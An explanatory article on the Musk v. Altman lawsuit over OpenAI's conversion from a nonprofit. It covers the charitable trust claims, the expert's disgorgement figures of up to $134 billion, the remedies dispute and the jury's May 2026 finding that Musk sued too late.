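# Musk v. OpenAI: disgorgement, damages and the conversion of a nonprofit AI lab

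## What Musk and OpenAI each say happened

In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk accused OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, of turning a charity he had helped fund into a commercial business. On 18 May 2026, a jury in the federal court in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. No court has decided whether OpenAI broke any duty attached to his money, or what it would owe if it did.

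### From charity to public benefit corporation

Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman (now its chief executive), Greg Brockman (now its president), the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever and several others. They wanted someone other than Google to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. To do this, they set up a nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc., now called the OpenAI Foundation. Musk and Altman were its first co-chairs.

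Musk gave the nonprofit about $38 million, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, January 2026). Some of it came in quarterly instalments of $5 million during 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million of it paid the rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020. Fortune (2025) put the gifts at around $45 million, and Musk once posted that he had given $100 million. But he testified that he gave $38 million "in strict monetary terms" and that OpenAI would not exist without him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

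Musk left the board in February 2018 after a quarrel over money and control. In March 2019 the nonprofit announced a for-profit subsidiary in which investors and employees could earn capped returns, and it then moved all its staff and nearly all its intellectual property there. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the for-profit in July 2019 and $2 billion in March 2021, agreed to invest another $10 billion in January 2023, and added $750 million in late 2024. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalization that made the for-profit a public benefit corporation, a company that can earn profits for shareholders while pursuing a stated public purpose. Afterward the nonprofit held about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan and did not object.

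Musk argues that this sequence amounts to taking a charity's property for private use. His main claim rests on charitable trust, a duty to use assets given for a charitable purpose only for that purpose. He also pleaded unjust enrichment, a claim that it would be unfair to let a defendant keep a benefit. By the time of trial, he mostly sought disgorgement, an order to give up a wrongful gain. Disgorgement is measured by what the defendant gained, while damages are measured by what the claimant lost, which explains how $38 million in gifts could support a claim for as much as $134 billion. Press reports often called Musk's demand "damages" anyway.

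Nine jurors heard the case as an advisory jury, whose findings guide the judge but do not bind her. As Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026) explained during the trial, they were to consider only whether Musk had proved his claims and brought them in time. The judge alone would have decided remedies in a second phase.

### How 26 claims became two

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and filed in federal court in August. By November the suit had grown to 26 claims, ranging from breach of contract and false advertising to antitrust violations and racketeering (Musk and Zilis, 2024, *Verified First Amended Complaint*). Musk's AI company, xAI, had joined him as a plaintiff, as had Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who also worked for him.

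The judge dismissed half of the claims early. OpenAI's motion for summary judgment (a request to win without a trial) lists thirteen dismissed claims against it, including breach of an express contract, self-dealing, breach of fiduciary duty to the nonprofit and both racketeering counts (OpenAI, 2025). She postponed the antitrust and unfair-competition claims to a later stage of the litigation. Five claims went forward to the exchange of evidence. In October 2025, the judge required Musk to choose between two of them, and he kept unjust enrichment and gave up the claim that he and his co-founders had an implied contract. That left four claims against OpenAI and its executives: unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud (a misleading breach of a duty of trust) and breach of charitable trust.

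Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the two fraud claims last, at Musk's request, on Friday 24 April 2026, with jury selection due on the Monday. Three months earlier she had ruled that the fraud evidence deserved a trial. In his filing, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026), Musk said he wanted to streamline the case around the claims closest to his "overriding goal" of holding OpenAI to its charitable mission. The blog, which follows AI litigation, points to a more practical reason. Musk had stopped asking for compensatory damages, and the judge had ruled that without them he could not seek punitive damages either, so a fraud verdict had become worth much less to him.

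Dropping fraud also meant that Musk did not have to prove he had relied on a false statement. That would have been awkward because he had testified before trial that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled."

The jury heard two claims against the OpenAI side. According to the verdict form, as described in Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the charitable trust claim was against Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit, and the unjust enrichment claim was against those three and the for-profit. Microsoft faced one claim, that it had aided and abetted the breach of trust.

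### Musk's evidence for a binding purpose

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law that courts often follow, a gift to a charity creates a charitable trust if it is made for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is made outright for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he gave his money on the terms that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and would make its technology open source, meaning free for others to use and build on.

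He had no signed document that said so. He had a founding charter, a trail of messages and one co-founder's private notes.

The certificate of incorporation of December 2015 gives the corporation's purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It commits OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" and says the corporation may not be organized for private gain. In messages from the same year, Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Musk answered that they had to discuss governance first, because he did not want to fund something that later went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. This exchange is probably the best evidence Musk had on the trust claim itself, since it took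 place before he gave the money and linked his funding to how OpenAI would be structured.

By September 2017 the founders agreed that AGI would cost far more than donors would give, and they were negotiating over a for-profit. On 20 September Musk broke off the talks by email. "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit," he wrote, and he said he would pay nothing more without a firm commitment. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Zilis. In November Brockman and Sutskever gave Musk ideas for raising more charitable money.

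Brockman kept notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained and called a diary. In September 2017, as he weighed Musk's terms for a for-profit, he wrote that this was the founders' only chance to "get out from Elon," and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He worried that accepting the terms would ruin both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics." On 6 November, after he and the others had met with Musk and reassured him, he wrote that they truly wanted a "b-corp," a for-profit company with a public mission. He wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt." Days later, under the heading "our plan," he wrote that it would be nice to be making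 the billions.

At trial, Musk's lawyers could compare these lines with the outcome. Brockman held a stake in the for-profit worth about $30 billion. Altman owned shares worth more than $1.65 billion in companies that have since signed large deals with OpenAI, including the chipmaker Cerebras and the fusion firm Helion Energy.

Brockman's journal notes are damaging, but they bear more directly on his honesty than on the terms of Musk's gifts. They show that Brockman wanted a for-profit and knew Musk had been led to expect something else. They reveal little about what conditions Musk had attached in 2015 and 2016, and most of his cash had arrived before Brockman wrote them (just under $10 million in rent came after Musk left the board). The notes were most relevant to the fraud claims, which Musk gave up. The November entry can also be read more kindly, as Brockman's reluctance to make a promise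 he might not keep. The continued assurances to Musk count against that reading. As late as January 2018, Brockman was telling him that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

### Why the judge sent the case to trial

Gonzalez Rogers had looked at much of this material before. In November 2024 Musk asked her to block the conversion while the case went on, which required him to show that he would probably win. She refused in March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she called the emails "highly suggestive" but wrote that there was also evidence Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself, and that whether a charitable trust existed at all "remains a toss-up."

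A toss-up was enough for Musk in January 2026 because the test had changed. On a motion for summary judgment, the judge reads the evidence in the light most favorable to the party opposing the motion, here Musk, and asks only whether a genuine dispute over an important fact remains.

OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing, the legal right to bring the claim, and that his gifts created no trust because they went to its general purposes. The judge rejected the standing argument. On the trust, OpenAI reasoned that a donor who gives a research nonprofit money for its research adds nothing to what the charity already does. The judge answered that the law does not require a donor to add a further condition when the gift already matches the charity's mission. For example, a donation to a hospital to support medical research can create a trust, even though a research hospital already does medical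 research. A condition that an open-source nonprofit stay an open-source nonprofit could also create one. Whether Musk had attached that condition was a disputed question of fact, so it needed a trial.

The judge was slightly more pointed about fraud, writing that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he meant to deceive Musk about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI objected that the assurances came too late to have prompted most of the gifts. She replied that the timing was relevant to the size of any award or to the time limit for suing, but did not defeat the claim. She also let the unjust enrichment claim proceed, on the theory that OpenAI had received a benefit under an implied understanding and then departed from it. She allowed these claims to continue without finding that Musk was right.

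### The defendants' answer

OpenAI replied that the charter and the emails describe a mission but contain no promise of a permanent corporate form. The open-source clause is qualified by "when applicable," and an amended certificate of April 2020 refers to distributing the technology for public benefit without mentioning open source. Brockman's assurance of January 2018 was only a promise to try. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said in The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that only Musk testified to false promises about the future structure, and that every other witness who addressed the point, including those Musk had called, contradicted him. Savitt is an advocate describing his own victory, but he does identify the weakness in Musk's case, which relied heavily on Musk's own word for the terms he described.

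The paperwork on the gifts also favored OpenAI. Musk gave first through YC.org, a charity that received money for OpenAI until the nonprofit had its own tax exemption, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, keeping only the right to recommend where it goes. Musk's agreements with these organizations described his contributions as unconditional and irrevocable. OpenAI argued that he therefore could not restrict the money that reached the nonprofit, and that the nonprofit's tax filings and audited accounts had never reported a restricted donation. The judge gave this less weight than OpenAI hoped, noting that Musk had used his right to advise and that neither side could name a time when the money had not gone where he directed. Still, a jury could have doubted Musk's account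 because he never put the terms in writing.

OpenAI's best evidence comes from the 2017 negotiations. Under a plan the founders discussed, Musk would have held a majority of a new for-profit and named four members of a twelve-seat board, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever named one each. In early 2018 he suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow." On OpenAI's account, Musk objected only to a for-profit he did not run, and he left when he could not run it. Musk told the jury that his majority was meant to shrink quickly as investors came in, and that the others had gone back on what they had agreed. According to the summary judgment order, he also insisted throughout the talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor."

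Neither version easily fits all the documents. If Musk had believed that the terms of his gift fixed the charity's form, he would not have spent months bargaining over shares in a commercial successor. But his offer to change the terms together, which the others turned down, does not obviously entitle them to change the terms without him, and Brockman's own notes drew that distinction. By the trial, Musk's position allowed for some commercial activity. Sarah Eddy, another of OpenAI's lawyers, said he was claiming that OpenAI had promised to keep the for-profit a "small adjunct" of the charity.

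OpenAI also argued that the for-profit had served the mission. Savitt and Eddy maintained that donations could never have paid for the computing power that AGI requires. The nonprofit's stake in the for-profit was worth roughly $200 billion at the time of the trial, and the defense said this made the nonprofit one of the best-funded charities in the world. By comparison, donors gave a total of about $133 million between 2016 and 2020, according to OpenAI's tax filings. Musk's lawyers replied that the deals with Microsoft had stripped the nonprofit of meaningful resources of its own.

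OpenAI also questioned Musk's motive for suing. He founded xAI in 2023 as a for-profit competitor, and in February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. In counterclaims that April, OpenAI (2025) called the offer a sham and the lawsuit part of Musk's campaign to seize the technological lead for himself. Musk tried to keep evidence about xAI from the jury. Gonzalez Rogers let most of it in because his credibility and financial incentives were "directly at issue," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Under questioning, Musk agreed that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk, and that xAI carries that risk. But he objected to converting a charity, which he called having your cake and eating it too.

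The same conduct supported OpenAI's defense of unclean hands, which lets a court refuse to help a claimant who has himself behaved unconscionably in the matter he is suing over. OpenAI said that Musk had tried to hire away its people to build a rival, some of them while he still sat on its board. Savitt showed jurors that Musk had helped recruit the researcher Andrej Karpathy to Tesla and had told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had no problem with pitching jobs to OpenAI staff. Musk answered, "I believe it's a free world."

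### Microsoft's separate position

Even if Musk was right about 2015, Microsoft would be liable for aiding and abetting only if it had known of the specific breach, rather than vaguely suspecting one, and had given substantial help. Its lawyers said that nobody had told the company about conditions on Musk's gifts, that it had found none in its checks before investing, and that it became OpenAI's partner only after Musk had left. OpenAI had also assured it in each investment agreement that the deal broke no obligation to anyone else. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk, who had his personal number, had not called to object to any of three milestones in the partnership.

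In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, asked colleagues whether OpenAI's big donors knew. Scott wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back." According to notes of an October 2020 meeting, Nadella spoke of needing to think through Musk's view of a "closed" OpenAI. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a jury could infer from this evidence that Microsoft had actual knowledge. But the court threw out Musk's separate unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft because he had shown no benefit that passed directly from him to the company.

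The jurors resolved none of these disputes. The verdict form had eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026), and the time limit came first. The jury found that both claims against the OpenAI side were filed too late, so it skipped the rest, as the form required. It never considered whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether Altman, Brockman or the nonprofit had breached one, whether anyone had been unjustly enriched, or whether Musk had unclean hands. It also did not reach the question about Microsoft, and Gonzalez Rogers dismissed that claim from the bench along with the others.

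## What OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to give up, and to whom

If Musk had won, Gonzalez Rogers would have had to decide how much of OpenAI's present value came from wrongdoing, and who should get it. Most of her figures came from Musk's expert witness, C. Paul Wazzan, a venture capitalist and an economist at the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group. On 16 January 2026 Musk filed a notice of the remedies he wanted (the January notice), based on Wazzan's work. It asked for $65.5 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.3 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026). Musk himself would have received the money. The notice sought no specific amount from Altman or Brockman.

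### How Wazzan reached $134 billion

According to a later summary in a court filing by OpenAI (2026), Wazzan calculated the figure for OpenAI by multiplying the current value of the for-profit by the nonprofit's share, and then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk. He put that fraction at 50 to 75 percent.

The low end, $65.5 billion, equals half the value of the nonprofit's stake in the for-profit. Investors valued the for-profit at $500 billion in October 2025, and the nonprofit held 26.2 percent of it, or $131 billion.

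Three-quarters of $131 billion is about $98 billion, but the high end of the range is $109.43 billion. Dividing that figure by 0.75 gives a stake worth about $146 billion, so Wazzan must have raised the value of the stake as well as Musk's portion of it. If the nonprofit's share stayed at 26.2 percent, the for-profit would have been worth about $557 billion. Neither the defendants' reply brief attacking the calculation nor the judge's order allowing it explains the higher value. The difference adds about $11 billion to the top of the range, but the total depends far more on the percentage credited to Musk, who was in effect asking for half to three-quarters of the charity's main asset.

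For Microsoft, Wazzan started from the company's gains and applied the same two percentages, 26.2 percent and then 50 to 75 percent. His low and high figures imply gains of roughly $102 billion and $128 billion. It is hard to see why the nonprofit's 26.2 percent belongs in this calculation, since it measures what the charity owns, not what Microsoft gained by helping anyone breach a trust. OpenAI made this point in its *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6*, which Microsoft joined.

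They also accused Wazzan of counting the same money twice, because his calculation for OpenAI was already supposed to capture every gain from Musk's contributions. Gonzalez Rogers deferred that problem until after the trial, but she wrote that Musk "cannot double recover" and that the two figures gave him "options for recovery." The $134 billion total is the sum of the two top figures. If those figures overlapped, Musk could not have collected that much even if he had won completely.

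### Where the 50 to 75 percent came from

Wazzan based the percentage on Musk's share of the early donations, the equity a 2017 proposal would have given him, his stake in xAI, and his nonfinancial contributions.

Musk supplied about 60 percent of OpenAI's seed funding, according to *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI* (Belanger, 2026). Wazzan counted only donations made before Musk left the board in 2018, arguing that early money had mattered more than gifts to an established organization. Asked when OpenAI had become established, he testified that this was "sort of a continuum." The cutoff makes a large difference, since Musk's $38 million is only about 29 percent of the $133 million that donors gave from 2016 to 2020. Early money is often worth more to a startup because the risk is greater, but Wazzan cited no evidence of how much more it was worth here.

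The 2017 proposal was a draft table of ownership shares in the for-profit that the founders were then discussing, and they never agreed on it. The defendants pointed out that its percentages were based on Musk investing $100 million in the new company and taking a larger part in running it, and he did neither. Musk's lawyers replied that Brockman and Sutskever had proposed the table, and that it was based on future investments by the others too. That reply helps the defendants more than Musk, because if everyone's percentage depended on money they had yet to invest, the table is weak evidence of what each had already contributed to the charity.

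The xAI stake has even less to do with OpenAI. Wazzan observed that Musk tends to own a large share of companies he helps found and listed five, but used only xAI, where Musk's stake was largest. Musk's lawyers argued that founding an AI startup was a better comparison than running a carmaker. That may be true, but Wazzan did not know how much Musk had invested in xAI or whether he held an executive job there.

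The case for including Musk's nonmonetary help in the calculation is stronger. Wazzan credited Musk with recruiting important staff, including Sutskever and another researcher, Durk Kingma. Wazzan called such help "very valuable" but never assigned it a value, and he admitted at his deposition that he did not know who Kingma was.

Wazzan also gave no formula for combining these inputs. When the defendants' lawyers asked how much of the 50 to 75 percent reflected donations, he said all of it. They asked whether that left nothing for the nonmonetary help, and he answered, "All of it is attributed to all of it." Musk's lawyers said the inputs were distinct but "mutually reinforcing." But only the money and the help were contributions to the nonprofit. The 2017 table shows what Musk might have received in a company with shareholders, and the xAI stake shows what he did receive in one.

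### The defendants' other objections

Wazzan had not worked out what anyone else contributed. "The other guys would reside in the piece that's left over," he testified, and he could not name them all. Briefly's *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI* reported OpenAI's complaint that he credited the scientists behind ChatGPT with zero percent of the nonprofit's value. Musk's lawyers replied that a share of donations is "inherently comparative," and that Wazzan had allowed for employees earlier in the calculation, when he valued their separate stake in the for-profit. That is a fair point about work done after 2019, when the for-profit began. But Wazzan agreed that employees had added to the nonprofit's value before then, and he never measured how much.

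The defendants also called Wazzan's method "made up" and "admittedly unprecedented," in a passage quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*. Musk's lawyers said it followed "well-accepted finance principles." But Wazzan had conceded that you would not find its third step, which produced the 50 to 75 percent, in a textbook.

A more serious problem was that Wazzan assumed every gain after the for-profit's creation was wrongful, when disgorgement reaches only the profit that came from the wrong. By the trial, Musk's own position allowed for some commercial activity, so some of the gain would presumably have been lawful even on his account. Musk replied that a financial expert may assume the defendants are liable and leave causation to other witnesses. He added that Microsoft, as an alleged accomplice, was liable for gains from OpenAI's breach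 as well as from its own acts. This is a good answer to the charge that Wazzan's testimony was improper, but it gives a judge no way to separate lawful profits from wrongful ones.

The claim was also odd because it would have had a charity pay a donor. Washington Examiner's *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft argued Wazzan had treated Musk as if he owned equity in the nonprofit, which they said was legally impossible. Wazzan conceded he had no reason to think Musk expected a financial return on his gifts. The January notice, quoted by The American Bazaar, defended the amount by comparing Musk to an early startup investor, who may make "many orders of magnitude" more than the original investment.

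The comparison is weak, because an investor bargains for a share of the profits and Musk had given that up by donating. He had a better argument in the law of disgorgement, which does not depend on what the claimant expected to earn and takes the profit away so that nobody gains by misusing property held in trust. That explains why a wrongdoer should lose the money, but not why a donor should receive it when the trust was supposed to benefit the public.

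A court could instead have ordered the return of Musk's $38 million with interest, treating the gifts as money given on a condition that failed. At 7 percent simple interest for ten years, for example, that would come to about $65 million, roughly a thousandth of Wazzan's lowest figure for OpenAI. The defendants would have kept everything they had built with the money, which was the result Musk was suing to prevent.

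### Why the judge let Wazzan testify

The defendants asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude the part of Wazzan's evidence that relied on the 50 to 75 percent range. At a hearing on 13 March, she expressed doubts about his analysis but was unwilling to exclude it based on "a five-page motion," according to PYMNTS's *Musk’s $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*. She said that without Wazzan, "this trial is done, because they have no evidence of damages, right?"

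Federal judges must keep unreliable expert testimony from a jury. The defendants cited a 2025 appeals court decision that there is no presumption in favor of letting an expert testify. They also cited an earlier antitrust case against Apple in which Gonzalez Rogers herself had excluded an economist for cherry-picking data. In her order of 25 March for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss the Apple ruling, and she cited the appeals court decision but sided with Musk.

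She wrote that the issue was whether Wazzan's method was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts, not whether she agreed with him. He had explained why each of his four inputs was relevant and had relied on financial literature and his own experience of funding startups. She was not much troubled by the lack of an accepted method, because Silicon Valley startups are hard to value and the facts were new. If he had picked convenient inputs, that was a reason to give his testimony less weight. She also cited passages in his report to reject the complaint that he had failed to compare Musk with other contributors.

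The judge accepted almost all of Musk's argument on causation. Wazzan could assume liability in his analysis, and if the jury found that only some claims or contributions had led to wrongful gains, it could accept part of his evidence and reject the rest. For Microsoft, the judge relied on a 2014 California case in which investors had bought stock in a company whose founders had violated their duties to the plaintiff. The court held that the investors could be made to give up the increase in their assets. The jury would have to decide which of Microsoft's investments, if any, had caused harm.

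The judge read the rules on experts fairly generously, but this committed her to very little. She had not adopted the 50 to 75 percent figure, and it soon became clear that she herself would decide how much weight it deserved.

### Why the amount was for the judge to decide

Musk had also asked for punitive damages. On 16 March, Gonzalez Rogers wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) that they were unlikely to be available. She ruled them out on 31 March after finding that Musk's claim for restitution was equitable, not legal, according to Daily Journal's *Musk can't seek punitive damages in OpenAI fraud case, judge rules* (2026).

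The distinction between legal and equitable claims comes from England, where courts of law awarded money for a claimant's losses and separate courts of equity dealt with trusts and other matters of conscience. American courts have merged the two, but a claimant generally has a right to a jury only on legal claims. Musk argued that his claim was legal because he wanted a sum of money, not a particular piece of property, for a benefit the defendants had received from him. But he also argued that ordinary compensation would not make up for the unauthorized use of his gifts. Claimants usually argue this to get equitable relief, which courts reserve for cases where money for losses is not enough. And Wazzan had measured the defendants' gains, not Musk's losses.

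Punitive damages went with that choice, because they are an addition to compensation for a loss.

The ruling also meant Musk had no right to have a jury set the amount. In March the judge had said she would not split the trial, but on 17 April she separated remedies from liability and kept the main financial questions for herself, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026).

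### Musk gives up the money

On 7 April, a week after losing punitive damages, Musk filed *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026), in which he no longer sought anything for himself. He wanted all "ill-gotten gains," including Microsoft's, to go to the nonprofit. Altman and Brockman would have to hand over the equity and other personal benefits they had obtained from the for-profit, along with profits from any deals in which they had conflicts of interest. Musk also asked for orders on how OpenAI was run and structured.

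Musk had a much better case for paying the nonprofit than for paying himself. A charitable trust exists to serve its purpose, not its donors, so if insiders and investors took its property, the natural remedy is to return it to the charity. Seeking the money for the nonprofit also meant that Musk could no longer be accused of taking a charity's money to enrich himself, the owner of a competitor. He cited a California statute that lets a person with standing sue to "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for" or otherwise remedy a breach of charitable trust. OpenAI disputed that he had standing to recover money for the nonprofit.

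OpenAI called the notice an ambush. It argued that three weeks before jury selection, Musk had abandoned the only remedy he had ever described and had given no amounts for its replacement. At the hearing on 13 March, the judge had asked whether Musk wanted the same remedy on all four claims then remaining, and his lawyer had said yes. The January notice had mentioned that Musk might later seek an injunction, but nothing in it indicated that the money would go to anyone other than him.

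OpenAI's most effective point came from Wazzan's deposition. When its lawyers asked him how much of the wrongful gain he had calculated for OpenAI was a gain by the nonprofit, he replied, "All of it." He also said that he had not analyzed the profits of any other OpenAI defendant. So the nonprofit would have owed Musk the $65.5 billion to $109.43 billion, and once it replaced him as the recipient, it would have owed that money to itself.

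OpenAI was right about that, and the new claim needed new numbers. Wazzan's separate figure for Microsoft still had some use, because Microsoft could have paid the nonprofit. But that figure covered only the part of Microsoft's gains that he traced to Musk's contributions. That limit made sense when Musk was to be paid, but a charity recovering its own property would have no reason to claim only one donor's share.

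Brockman's stake of almost $30 billion was another possible figure for disgorgement. After he disclosed it on the witness stand on 4 May, Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported. The judge would not have needed an economist to value his shares, but she would have needed some basis for deciding how much of the $30 billion was a wrongful gain and how much was fair pay for building the company. The evidence on Altman was thinner, because the $1.65 billion he held in companies that did business with OpenAI was the value of his shares, not his profit from those deals.

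The judge had "significant reservations" about Musk's promise to take nothing. She ordered him to file a sworn waiver of any award to himself, xAI or any fund he controlled, according to MLex's *Musk ordered by US judge to file pledge to not benefit* (2026). Such a waiver could prevent Musk from receiving the money, but xAI would still gain an advantage if the case weakened OpenAI.

News reports mostly combined the January number with the recipient named in April. During closing arguments, Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* put the claim at up to $134 billion for the nonprofit, although Wazzan had calculated that the nonprofit itself would owe about $109 billion of that.

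Rounding explains some of the variation in the totals. The top figures add up to $134.49 billion, which the Washington Examiner rounded to $135 billion, while *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Delouya and Gold, 2026) gave around $130 billion. Photo captions from Snappr (2026) gave $150 billion, which is too far off to be rounding. A higher valuation of OpenAI could account for it. The nonprofit's stake had risen to roughly $200 billion by the trial, and 75 percent of that is $150 billion, before adding anything for Microsoft. But the April notice gave no total, so Musk had not formally asked the court to award the nonprofit any of these amounts.

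### The hearing on 18 May

Gonzalez Rogers scheduled the remedies phase for Monday 18 May, the day the jury began to deliberate, and planned to hear it without the jurors, according to Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026). The timing was unusual because she would hear evidence about what the defendants owed before anyone had found them liable. Shortly beforehand, Local News Matters noted that Musk had not yet explained how the payment to the "OpenAI charity" would work.

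OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the lawyers had started arguing about remedies that Monday when the jury came back after two hours. The dismissal that followed ended the hearing without a ruling on Wazzan's percentage or on any amount for the nonprofit.

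## Whether Musk sued too late

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing. If a claimant misses it and the defendant objects, the court has to dismiss the claim, however good the evidence. Legislatures set these deadlines because memories fade and records disappear, and because people need to know when an old dispute can no longer lead to a lawsuit. Musk filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024, and the court counted back from that date, not from the filing date of the state suit he had withdrawn in June.

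Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw, which puts the cutoffs at 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. MLex, however, described the verdict form as using August 2021 for both claims against the OpenAI side. The cutoff for Microsoft, which Musk added to the suit in November 2024, was November 2021. The discrepancy over unjust enrichment hardly matters, because OpenAI said Musk knew enough by 2019 or 2020, before either possible cutoff, and Musk said he found out in late 2022, after both.

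The time limit for suing normally starts to run when the harm occurs. Under the discovery rule, it can start later if the claimant neither knew of the harm nor had reason to suspect it. *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026) explains that OpenAI had to prove at trial that the alleged harm came before the cutoff. If OpenAI proved this, Musk could still rely on the discovery rule by persuading the jurors that he "did not know of facts that would have caused a reasonable person to suspect" the harm, and could not have found them with reasonable diligence. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI quoted a California decision under which the time starts once a claimant learns "facts that should raise suspicion and trigger a further investigation."

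### What Musk knew before August 2021

OpenAI's timeline began in 2017, when Musk stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million during the quarrel over a for-profit. He left the board in February 2018, and he had testified before trial that he was already suspicious in 2017. But the for-profit did not exist in 2017, so it is hard to see how a claim about moving the charity's assets into it could have started that year. The 2017 date was a stronger defense against the fraud claims, which concerned assurances Musk received that September.

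The evidence from the next two years is stronger. Musk admitted receiving a term sheet (a summary of proposed investment terms) for the for-profit that OpenAI launched in 2019. Subburam, who used an AI tool to draft the legal arguments but took the testimony from courthouse reporting, quotes Musk's explanation for not objecting: "if you've got a capped profit situation, it hasn't violated the nonprofit's goal." Altman had also told him that investors understood they "should never expect a profit." A Washington Post reporter told PBS that Musk also said he had read only the first page of some documents he was sent. That was a poor answer, though it may well be true of a man running several companies, because the discovery rule depends on what he would have learned if he had been reasonably careful.

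In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the press release announcing the for-profit. Musk asked him to "be explicit" that Musk had no financial interest in it. This reply is probably the most awkward document for Musk on timing, because it shows that he knew about the new company and protected his own position without asking OpenAI to stop. Still, someone can know that a charity has a for-profit subsidiary without knowing that the charity has broken a trust. Many charities lawfully own businesses, and Musk tried to put OpenAI in that group with his testimony about the cap.

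Musk's tweet of September 2020 is harder to explain. He wrote that OpenAI seemed "the opposite of open" and was "essentially captured by Microsoft," and he stopped paying the rent on its offices the same month. He conceded that he had known about Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion in July 2019. At trial he complained that OpenAI had closed its technology and come to serve private investors, much the same complaint he had made in the tweet, eleven months before the cutoff. Microsoft's second investment, $2 billion in March 2021, also came before the cutoff, but OpenAI hardly needed it to show that Musk had grounds for suspicion.

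Musk testified that after the tweet, Altman reassured him by text that OpenAI was staying on its mission as a nonprofit. Subburam treats such messages as evidence of justifiable reliance, meaning that Musk reasonably believed what Altman told him. Musk had to prove reliance only for the fraud claims he had dropped, but a reassurance can still matter to the discovery rule, since a reasonable person might stop asking questions after getting one. But Altman's text was a weak reason for Musk to stop asking, because by his own account he had distrusted his co-founders since 2017, and he had just accused OpenAI in public.

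### The argument for 2023

Musk argued that the breach was not complete until 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion deal removed the caps on investors' profits, or at least that he was not aware of it before then (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Law360 puts his realization slightly earlier, in late 2022, and FindLaw connects it to OpenAI's valuation of $20 billion. Both claims would have been timely if the limitations period began on any of these dates. Musk testified that the Microsoft deal had made him "concerned they were really trying to steal the charity" (Quartz, 2026).

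The caps on investors' returns give this argument some support. Under the 2019 structure, investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, and anything beyond that was meant for the nonprofit. A donor could reasonably have accepted capped returns as a way to pay for computers, then objected when the cap was removed. Musk's lawyers added that the 2023 deal gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's intellectual property and a larger, long-term stake.

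But the argument fits badly with the rest of his case. His lawyers told the jury that OpenAI had abandoned its mission by moving its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit, and most of that happened in 2019. Wazzan, his financial expert, treated every gain since the for-profit's creation as wrongful. If the 2019 structure was lawful, Musk could claim only the gains from what changed in 2023, presumably a much smaller amount. If it was unlawful, he sued more than five years after learning its main features.

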